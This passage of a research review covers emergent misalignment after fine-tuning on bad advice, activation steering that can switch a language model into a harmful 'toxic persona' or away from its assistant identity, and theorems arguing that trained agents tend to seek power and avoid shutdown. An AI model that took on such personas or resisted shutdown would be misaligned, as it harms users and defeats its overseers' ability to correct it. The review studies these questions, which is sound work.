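where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. Finally, they removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training. These models became generally misaligned, so the narrow solution wasn't a stable resting point for ordinary training.

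One possible explanation is that a condition such as "only on medical questions" greatly increases the loss when it fails. Suppose a narrow model recognizes 95% of medical questions and gives the bad answer a probability of 90% on those, but only 0.1% on the questions it misses. A general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 80%. The narrow model gives it a higher probability on average, but its average loss is 0.45, compared with 0.22 for the general model, because the loss rises steeply as the probability of the bad answer approaches zero. However, language models are good at recognizing medical questions, which weakens this explanation. The condition may work badly only early in training, but that could be enough for training to move towards the general solution first.

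Another explanation is that a language model wrote the bad advice in response to a short instruction to be subtly harmful. Subtle harmfulness may be easier to learn as a general trait than as one that depends on the topic.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this explanation is incomplete, because fine-tuning on chemistry answers that people wrote on a question-and-answer website also caused broad misalignment. The lowest-rated answers had a larger effect, but the highest-rated ones had some effect too. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken a model's earlier safety training even when the new examples aren't harmful.

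*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports a search for a narrow solution that varied the learning rate schedule while training one model on examples of risky financial advice. Another version of the paper gives the number of schedules as 29. No schedule led to clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, but all the schedules may have led to the same region of weights.

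The starting model also affects the details. Its activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards.

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific mechanism, which is that networks represent many features in overlapping directions, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. In several models, features linked to data that caused misalignment were closer to harmful features than were features linked to other data. Removing the training examples nearest to the harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. Other explanations involve features in the activations that represent a harmful persona.

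The effect also depends on experimental details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the models' apparent, almost immediate recovery after a few good examples depended largely on the length of the answers. With answers of equal length, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores for the same answers can change substantially with the judge or the threshold, and describes the cause of the broad generalization as an open question.

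### Near in weights and near in behaviour

In all three lines of research, the starting model helps determine which solution training finds when several fit the new task equally well. Pretraining affects which continuations of a signal lie near the network's weights, which correct answers a model already gives, and whether "harmful" is easier to learn than "harmful on medical questions". But density, KL divergence, norm and robustness can each favour different solutions.

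Emergent misalignment shows most clearly that a solution can be nearer to the original model in weights but further from it in behaviour. Training reached the general solution, which had a smaller norm than the narrow one but about twice the KL divergence from the original model, even on medical questions. This doesn't contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because their claim about staying close to the original model applies to training on a model's own answers, and the examples of bad advice came from another model.

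Density measures how often random noise around the weights gives a good policy. Gradient descent follows a slope instead of sampling at random, so it can reach a solution even where the density is low. In the two-weight example, noise around (0.5, 0) almost never gives a good policy, but gradient descent from the same point reaches one easily. A high density makes a solution easy to find by chance, but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

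The robustness test comes closer to measuring local volume, but it covered only the small additions and kept their size fixed, so its results aren't comparable with densities measured by perturbing a whole model. Unlike KL divergence, norms and densities depend on the scale of a network's units.

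## Redirecting a trained policy with a small change

Most changes to a trained network either have no effect on its outcome or make it worse at everything, but a few make it competently reach a different outcome. The two-weight policy, which steps right with probability sigmoid(ab), shows all three effects. Moving its weights from (2, 3) to (1, 6) doesn't change its behaviour. Shrinking both weights to a tenth of their size makes the agent wander, stepping right 51.5% of the time. Reversing the sign of a makes the agent step left 99.8% of the time, as often as it originally stepped right.

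A change steers a policy if it passes a test with three parts:

- **Intended outcome:** the agent brings about the outcome that the change was meant to produce.
- **Competence:** it pursues the new outcome about as well as it pursued the old one.
- **New situations:** the same change, or the same recipe for making it, works in situations that played no part in finding it.

Damage to a policy can look like redirection. A mouse that stops reaching the cheese may have a new goal, or it may no longer be able to navigate the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports that adding random numbers to the network's activations, about as large as those in a successful steering change, made the policy incoherent.

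### One goal in a maze

That network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, and it learned in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers found eleven channels by eye whose activations tracked the cheese's position.

To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. They measured the effect at decision squares, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the replacement changed the most likely move in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move still changed in 11%, so the channels carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location.

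The researchers then set a single activation in one channel to a large positive value. The mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze, even though the other 32,767 activations at that layer were unchanged. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path. In mazes of 13 × 13 cells, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

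These figures are per-move probabilities, not success rates. At 0.647 per move, the mouse has about a 1.3% chance of following a ten-move path without deviating, although it can stray and still arrive. The edits worked best near the usual route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

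For a second kind of intervention, the researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese and used the difference as a steering vector. Subtracting this vector made the mouse ignore the cheese in most of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. A vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. The vector therefore acts more like a signal that cheese is at a particular location than like a general desire for cheese. Anyone can compute a new vector for a new maze, so the method passes the third part of the test even though a single vector does not.

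The network also had no single fixed goal to redirect. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* concludes that its goals are redundant, spread over many channels and dependent on context. In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. It improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance, although of the two only the walking distance affects the reward.

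### Several goals in one agent

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a post about a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained on a game in which it had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. In a test maze without locks, where it could go straight to any of them, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key, but only 52% of the time.

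The thesis explains the first switch by suggesting that raising all the activations in this layer imitates a later stage of the game, since they start out strongly negative and rise towards zero as the agent collects things. Adding a single number changes the target and leaves navigation largely intact, but it gives poor control over which target the agent pursues. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.30 led the agent to the red key 75% of the time, and nobody could predict which value would lead to which target. The results come from one small network and mostly from one point in its training.

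Craftax is a more varied game, modelled on Minecraft, that rewards an agent for dozens of achievements such as gathering resources, fighting monsters and crafting tools. Researchers trained an agent on it for a billion steps, using a transformer with about five million weights, and hoped to find a general planner that they could give a new goal. They first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the agent's current goal from its activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that read the goal from the game's raw observations. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors did not redirect the agent.

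Changing weights worked better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, and then transplanted a small part of the changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to match the fine-tuned copy's return on the new reward.

The weights that mattered seemed specific to each goal. The researchers think the transplants strengthened existing reflexes, such as "if there is coal nearby, mine it", and found no common set of weights that could be set to give the agent an arbitrary goal. Nearly all the new rewards were for things the agent already did in ordinary play. Each transplant was a small change, but finding it took a training run.

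### Policies built to be steered

Designers can also train a policy to be steerable. A goal-conditioned network receives a goal g along with each observation o, and outputs the probability of each action, π_w(a|o, g). The goal varies during training, so the same weights have to produce different behaviour for different values of g. After training, changing g redirects the agent.

In another design, the goal determines the policy's weights. *Hyper-GoalNet*, by Zhou, Yao and colleagues, generates a robot's policy with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes the current scene and a picture of the desired one as input, and outputs a policy for getting from one to the other. The policy does not receive the goal as input. The system learned from demonstrations and did better than conventional goal-conditioned networks, especially when the starting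 scenes varied a lot.

In *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies*, Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues use a command such as "achieve a return of 300" instead of a picture. They point out that many behaviours may satisfy the same command, which is a problem for a network that learns by imitating past examples. Suppose a policy has one weight θ and earns a return of θ². Both θ = ½ and θ = −½ earn ¼. A network trained with the usual squared error to predict the weight from the return will output their average, θ = 0, which earns a return of 0.

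Their method avoids averaging by training two networks in a loop:

1. The generator receives a desired return and writes the weights of a policy.
2. The policy plays an episode, and the algorithm stores its weights with the return it earned.
3. The evaluator learns to predict the return from the weights.
4. The generator adjusts its output until the evaluator's prediction matches the command.

The generator only has to find one of the weight settings that satisfy the command. The evaluator scores a policy by its actions in a few learned test situations, so it ignores much of the redundancy in the weights. Two settings that differ only by a swap of hidden units get the same score, so training doesn't push the generator from one to the other. After training, a single generator could produce policies with any return seen during training. This passes the test for a command that specifies *how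 much* reward to earn, but users can't choose among the policies that earn that amount.

### A space in which nearby policies have similar returns

Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, replace weight space with a smaller space designed for steering. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each state:

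d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here γ is the discount factor. The policy's position in the new space, h, is the average of some learned features of (s, a) under this measure. Equivalent weights therefore have the same position, as do policies that differ only in states they never visit. This space therefore cannot separate two goals that produce the same training behaviour.

The method has six steps:

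1. Train many agents with different trade-offs between two or more rewards, and record episodes from finished and half-trained agents.
2. Train an encoder to turn an unordered sample of states and actions from one episode into a vector h.
3. Train a decoder to reproduce the agent's actions from h and the current state. A penalty keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so that the space has few gaps.
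4. Add a contrastive loss, which pulls policies with similar returns together and pushes those with different returns apart.
5. Train predictors that estimate each return from h.
6. To get a new policy, choose a target for one return and a limit for another, and adjust h by gradient descent until the predictions meet both. The decoder then acts on the result.

In the last step, h may move only in directions in which nearby training policies differ. Without this restriction, h drifted into regions where the predictors were wrong and the decoder no longer produced coherent behaviour. Similarly, most directions in ordinary weight space lead away from competent policies.

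Li and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using 100 random pairs of a forward-movement target and an energy limit. In one case, they started from a fast, wasteful policy with a forward return of about 8,000 and an energy return of about −4,000, and searched for a policy with a forward return of 6,000 and an energy return of at least −3,000. The table compares the full method with versions that each lack one component.

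| Version | Searches that succeeded | Error from the target | Violation of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98% | 11.67% | 0.13% |
| No contrastive loss | 11% | 40.8% | 44.13% |
| Contrastive loss that ignores the order of returns | 55% | 25.47% | 8.93% |
| No penalty for smoothness | 62% | 12.44% | 3.56% |

The first column comes from the method's own predictors, and the other two come from running the policies. The search needed no further training or practice in the environment. But only the numbers in the combinations were new; the robot, the environment and the two rewards were the same as in training.

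### Directions in language models

Ordinary language models are not designed to have such a space, yet shifting their activations along a single direction can change their behaviour broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the directions behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.

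The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

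The ten features have different effects. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. The models that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data each showed a different mix of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixes.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a broader direction in three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They took each model's average activations as an ordinary assistant and subtracted the mean of its average activations while playing hundreds of characters. Shifting a model's activations away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity. When asked to act as a debugger, one steered model introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience.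 Larger shifts often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

In the other direction, Lu and colleagues used a limit in place of a constant push. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold, they replace the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. With a threshold of 5, a position of 3 becomes 5, while a position of 7 stays the same. Applied to 8 of one model's 64 layers and 16 of another's 80, this cut harmful answers to prompts that impose a harmful character by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. About two fifths of the harmful answers remained. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these tests, which may flatter the outcome, though the settings also helped in several longer conversations.

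Other directions control narrower behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that pushing a model along a single direction can switch the language it writes in, without changing the meaning of its answer or harming its task performance if the push is applied at a suitable layer. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), pushing a Llama model one way along a direction lowered its rate of "derailed" responses from 40% to 0%, and pushing it the other way raised the rate to 86%. The text stayed fluent, and at the higher rate the model asked several clarifying questions instead of answering. The strongest pushes were about as large as the model's typical activations at the layer where they were applied.

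### How often steering fails

Steering sometimes has no effect, or the opposite of the intended one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures by cause. The most common, with a prevalence of 30% to 90% across the groups tested, was that the model's activations on the prompt pointed away from the concept. This suggests that the model did not represent the concept there at all. In another 10% to 27% of cases, the model was so sensitive to small disturbances that steering achieved almost nothing. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a vector is more reliable if the examples used to build it all shift the activations in a similar direction.

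Loss of competence is also common. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), experts judged answers from seven models steered to speak like people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. This test is demanding because the output should be impaired in a specific way. The experts classed 77 of 272 answers (28%) as merely scrambled. Among the rest, success depended on the prompt. Steering produced the intended type of impairment in 22 of 26 answers when the model retold *Cinderella*, but in 11 of 25 when it described where it lived.

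Stronger steering does not solve the problem. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), misalignment rose as the steering got stronger, then fell as the output degenerated. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that strong steering ruined a model's performance on a related type of logic problem, unless the researchers applied it only to the intended type.

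Steering can also bring out behaviours it was not aimed at. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), fine-tuned models had learned two behaviours together. Steering them towards one raised it to 100% and also brought out the other, which did not happen in a model without that fine-tuning. A direction may also work less well in reverse. In the small artificial tasks of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), one direction could make a model broadly misaligned but only partly undo misalignment that came from training.

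### Shared competence or separate reflexes

Simplicity is one reason to expect capable agents to be steerable. Suppose an agent must learn to fetch any of 100 objects in a maze. Describing how to navigate takes 10,000 bits, and describing each object takes 50. A hundred separate policies would require about a million bits, while one navigator with a variable for the current target would require about 15,000. The shared navigator also improves with every episode, whereas a separate policy learns only from episodes with its own target. If training favours simple solutions, it should therefore produce one shared skill and a compact goal variable, and changing that variable would redirect the agent.

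The argument doesn't cover the case where the hundred policies together act exactly like the shared navigator. The two designs then compute the same function, so the bias of random weights towards simple functions doesn't favour either one. Which is more likely depends instead on how much of weight space implements each design. The shared design should occupy more, because it needs fewer units and leaves the rest free to vary, but the steering experiments don't measure this.

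A theorem partly supports the argument. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent with low enough regret on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from its policy. *General agents contain world models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. But the theorem is about the information in the policy, regardless of the network's internal structure. It would also apply to a huge lookup table of responses that performed well enough, and such a table would have no goal variable to change.

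Looking inside networks gives mixed evidence. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from reward alone. The network stores its future moves in particular channels, extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and abandons plans that run into obstacles. Reflexes alone can't explain this. But Sokoban always has the same aim, so the network never needed to plan for a different one.

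The Craftax agent had many aims but still seemed to rely on reflexes. This is probably because its observations, which include its inventory, usually show what to do next, as the success of the probes on raw observations suggests. An agent in this position does not need to store its goal separately. Training should favour a goal variable most strongly when the same observation calls for different actions depending on the goal, as in the training of goal-conditioned networks.

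Successful steering doesn't prove that such a variable exists either. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained language models to read a list of moves and write the state after each one. They then edited a model's internal representation of the current state without changing the written text. If the model computes from that representation, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind.

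By contrast, ordinary steering vectors for two language tasks, forming the past tense and translating into Spanish, pushed the model towards the right answers without recreating the state it normally uses. They were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the change that normally occurs in the model when it performs the task, and vectors of the normal size had little effect. Transplanting the model's own activations at that layer had almost no effect.

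A stricter test for a shared goal variable is to aim the agent at something it never pursued in training. The maze network partly passes, since changing one activation can draw it to squares where it never found cheese, though less reliably the further they are from its usual route. The Craftax transplants don't test this, because they strengthened goals the agent already had. Language models may be easier to redirect toward new goals, since their pretraining text describes people pursuing almost any goal.

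## Why most goal settings lead to the larger set of outcomes

Designers can also redirect an agent before training by changing its reward. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that most versions of a reward lead an agent to the larger of two sets of outcomes if rearranging that reward can move the agent's choice from the smaller set to the larger one in several different ways. Staying alive usually leaves more outcomes open than dying, so they argue that most rewards would lead a capable agent to protect itself and keep its options open.

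### Six versions of one goal

The first example is the video game Pac-Man. The character has a deadly ghost on its left and the rest of the maze on its right. In a simplified version, the game has three possible endings: death, a cherry or an apple. Going left leads to death, while going right leaves both fruits within reach.

Suppose the agent picks the outcome with the highest utility, a number for how much it values that outcome. The three utilities are 10, 5 and 0, and there are six ways to assign them:

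| Death | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Two versions lead to death and four to survival. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns the first row into the third, and swapping those of death and the apple turns it into the last. The same two swaps turn the second row into the fourth and fifth. Each version that leads to death can therefore be turned into two that lead to survival, and these pairs don't overlap. Any three different utilities would give the same split.

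### The theorem

A decision procedure takes a parameter θ, such as a list of utilities, and p(X|θ) is the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set X. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes (death) and B the larger one (the two fruits). A parameter favours B if p(B|θ) is greater than p(A|θ), and A if p(B|θ) is less than p(A|θ). The orbit of θ contains every allowed parameter that can be made by rearranging the entries of θ. The table shows one complete orbit, with all rearrangements allowed.

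A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. It is n-fold retargetable if, for every orbit, there are n rearrangements φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions:

1. Each one turns every parameter in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The results are all allowed parameters.
3. Two different rearrangements never give the same result, even if they start from different parameters.

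By the theorem, every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. To see why, suppose that k parameters in an orbit favour A. Rearrangements can be undone, so φ₁ sends these k parameters to k distinct parameters, all of which favour B. Similarly, φ₂ sends them to another k, and the third condition rules out any overlap. Together, the n rearrangements give nk parameters that favour B. In the Pac-Man example, k and n are both 2, which gives the four versions that lead to survival.

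Some parameters may make A and B equally likely. If we count these ties, B is at least as likely as A for at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in every orbit. If n is 500, this fraction is 99.8%.

### Which procedures qualify

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) had earlier proved a similar result for optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli show that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. If B contains n rearranged copies of A, any procedure that chooses using only the expected utilities of its options favours B at least n times as often as it favours A. Even an agent that picks the lowest-utility outcome survives in four of the six versions.

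Another example is a satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes that are good enough. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 both qualify. The agent is certain to survive in the two versions where death is worth 0, and has an even chance of surviving in the other four. The theorem holds because death is never more likely than survival, though in most versions the two are equally likely.

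An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also qualifies, since it survives two times in three whatever its utilities are. No parameter favours death, so the three conditions hold trivially. But changing the utilities doesn't redirect this agent, so retargetability in the technical sense doesn't imply that an agent can be steered. The agent has to pick a random *outcome* and then reach it, because pressing random buttons could take Pac-Man straight to the ghost.

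A procedure that always chooses death does not qualify, because no rearrangement changes its choice.

### Trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli then apply the theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for reinforcement learning because rewards are rare.

The first example is the agent's first move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. If each move has its own reward and the agent picks the move with the highest reward, at least four times as many versions of the reward lead it to pick some other move as lead it to pick down. The same holds for a simple learner that tries the moves, estimates their rewards and then picks the move with the highest estimate.

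But if every move except down leads to death, and the rewards depend on what happens later, most versions favour going down, because only that move lets the player reach the rest of the game. So whether most versions favour a move can depend on whether the rearrangement applies to actions or to their eventual outcomes.

Next, they give each possible screen after 1,000 steps its own reward. Far more of these screens require leaving the first room than staying in it, because the other rooms allow many more combinations of location, score and items. If 10,000 screens required leaving and 100 required staying, at least 100 times as many versions of the reward would favour leaving as staying.

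The analysis of learning algorithms uses a simpler reward, which adds up fixed values for the items the agent holds at the end. The parameter θ has only four entries, one for each kind of item, so an orbit has at most 24 versions of θ. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so no rearrangement of the values can make it leave. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values makes it leave. The better algorithm is therefore simply retargetable, and in every orbit at least as many versions of θ favour leaving as favour staying.

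The argument has a gap because the agent can also finish with both items. If all the values are positive, both items together are worth more than either alone, so an agent that fully maximized its reward would leave in every version. The conclusion still holds, but not because of the swap.

Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable, because they can find and reach more outcomes. They speculate that, for most rewards, sufficiently advanced training would produce agents that seek power in the real world. This part of the paper is a semi-formal argument about what algorithms can explore, and it does not measure how trained agents respond when the item values change.

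### Goal settings and network weights

In the theorem, the parameter θ is usually a reward or utility function, not the weights that training produces from it. The theorem counts versions of θ and gives each the same importance. It does not measure the volume of weights that produces each outcome, or how likely designers are to choose a given reward.

One could use the weights themselves as θ, but rearranging them rarely redirects an agent. In the two-weight policy, swapping a and b doesn't change the behaviour, because it depends only on their product. In a large network, an arbitrary rearrangement would mix weights from different layers and destroy the agent's competence.

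Reversing the sign of a does redirect the two-weight agent. This is not a rearrangement, but the same counting argument works for any reversible change, and it can be extended from counts to volumes. Let W_A and W_B be the sets of weights whose policies favour A and B, and let μ be the initialization distribution. Suppose that n reversible transformations of weight space each send W_A into W_B, that their results don't overlap, and that none of them changes μ. Then

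μ(W_B) ≥ n × μ(W_A)

For the two-weight policy, reversing the sign of *a* turns weights that favour right into weights that favour left, and vice versa. So if positive and negative values of *a* are equally likely, the two behaviours have the same volume.

Larger networks have a similar symmetry between actions. If a network has one output unit for each action, swapping the weights that feed two of these units swaps the two actions, and common initialization methods make both versions equally likely. But swapping actions doesn't generally swap long-term outcomes. Swapping "left" and "right" in a policy that stays in the first room would make the agent walk the wrong way at every step, which would probably not help it find the sword. Extending the theorem to weights would require transformations that redirect the agent while keeping it competent, and nobody has a general method for finding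 them.

Even with such transformations, the inequality applies only to untrained networks. The chance that training ends in W_B also depends on ρ, the factor introduced earlier for how strongly training favours the weights there. The probability of ending in W_B is guaranteed to be at least n times that of ending in W_A only if ρ is at least as large in W_B as in W_A. Designers usually break this condition deliberately, because they choose rewards to make some outcomes more likely than others.

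### Goals that fit the training rewards

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, bring training into the argument, but they still count goals rather than weights. They assume that the agent learns a reward function as its goal, and that this function may differ from the one its designers used. The training-compatible goals are those for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, these goals include both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".

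After training, the agent enters a new situation, where it can shut down or continue. It has never visited any of the states it can reach from there, so rearranging their rewards gives another goal compatible with training. If the agent shuts down, it enters a final state, where it receives the reward only once. If it continues, it can reach other states and return to them repeatedly.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent can enter a state and stay there for a reward of 0.5 per step. Staying is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the agent shuts down if the shutdown state has a reward of 10. If we swap the two rewards, staying is worth 100 and shutting down only 0.5, so the agent continues. Each state that the agent can revisit often enough allows another such swap. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if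 n is nine.

To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that each training-compatible goal is equally likely to result from training. Their other simplifying assumptions include non-negative rewards, a high discount factor and a new situation from which no training state is reachable.

Equal chances are hard to reconcile with how trained agents behave. Suppose an agent has learned to value red objects, and four of 20 unseen states contain one. There are 4,845 ways to assign the same rewards to four of the 20 states, and only one matches "red objects", so a goal drawn at random would nearly always be an arbitrary list of states. But Brown and Young's agents had fairly consistent preferences for colours and shapes, including in combinations they had never seen.

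If only goals based on such features are allowed, swapping the rewards of two states usually gives a goal that isn't allowed, which violates the theorem's second condition. The values of the features would have to be rearranged instead, as with the item values in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Whether most of the resulting goals lead to avoiding shutdown depends on which features the shutdown state shares with the other states.

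### Real goals are not random rearrangements

Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an agent. Designers choose a reward with some care, so we can't tell how likely they are to end up with a bad rearrangement by counting the bad ones.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of ways to rearrange the person's values so that they favour a crime. But it hardly changes the chance that the person commits one, because their values did not come from shuffling numbers among the options. Thorstad argues that a capable agent with reasonable training data would also be unlikely to end up with such values by chance.

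Thorstad offers a response from the language model GPT-4o as evidence that capable systems need not pursue a crude goal at any cost. Asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this shows only that the model understands the objection to doing so. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) had already replied to this kind of argument by arguing that an AI might know what people want and still not do it. The theorems don't settle the disagreement, because they don't model how an agent acquires its values.

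### What counts as one outcome

The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we counted death by each of three ghosts in the Pac-Man game as a separate outcome, there would be five outcomes. A death would then have the highest utility in three fifths of every orbit of five different utilities, although nothing important about the game would have changed.

Thorstad uses this weakness to construct a counterexample, replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

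Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then designers could remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that it gives up the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. The count is least arbitrary when the designers fix what the reward can distinguish, as with the four item values.

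### More options and more power

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In Thorstad's notation, the power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the best return the agent can get from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each final outcome in Pac-Man gives a constant reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1, on every later step. A state from which the agent can reach only death has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose either fruit has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

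Seeking power in this sense need not harm anyone else. Thorstad notes that an agent may seek it to help people or save whales. The 2019 paper conjectures that optimal policies tend to gather resources in ways that harm other agents when γ is close to 1, but the theorems don't prove this. An agent can also value power without being willing to do anything to get it. For example, money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it.

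In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and uses decision theory to ask what it would be rational for the agent to do. He finds three biases, towards leaving less to chance, preserving the agent's current desires and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, an agent that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first. Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

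Even the bias towards preserving desires is contested. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments about instrumental convergence also need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

The existing theorems mostly assume particular kinds of environment and rewards that add up over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) instead allows any utilities over final outcomes, provided that every rearrangement of them is equally likely. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power, but without knowing more about an agent's goals, one can't always say which of two options gives it more power.

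Whether an agent prefers the larger set of outcomes depends on the kind of goal it has. Suppose there are six possible outcomes and two doors. The first door lets the agent choose between two of the outcomes. The second gives it an 80% chance of choosing among three others, and otherwise leads to the sixth. An agent that wants exactly one of the six outcomes prefers the second door in four of the six possible cases. An agent that wants to avoid exactly one outcome prefers the first door if that outcome is the sixth, and is otherwise indifferent.

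This problem disappears if one option lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes, because no goal makes another option better. Tarsney therefore thinks the tendency to seek power is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That power also has to be worth what the agent gives up and risks to get it.

### Turner's later cautions

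In a 2022 dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner now criticizes this kind of reasoning and regrets spending thousands of hours on proofs about power-seeking.

The theorems make it easy to treat the reward as the agent's goal. In common training algorithms, however, the reward controls how strongly each update reinforces the agent's recent actions. A network trained this way may learn to pursue something other than reward, or may not pursue any goal consistently. Turner and Tadepalli warn about this in a footnote. Turner also came to agree with critics that optimal policies are a misleading guide to real agents, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex.

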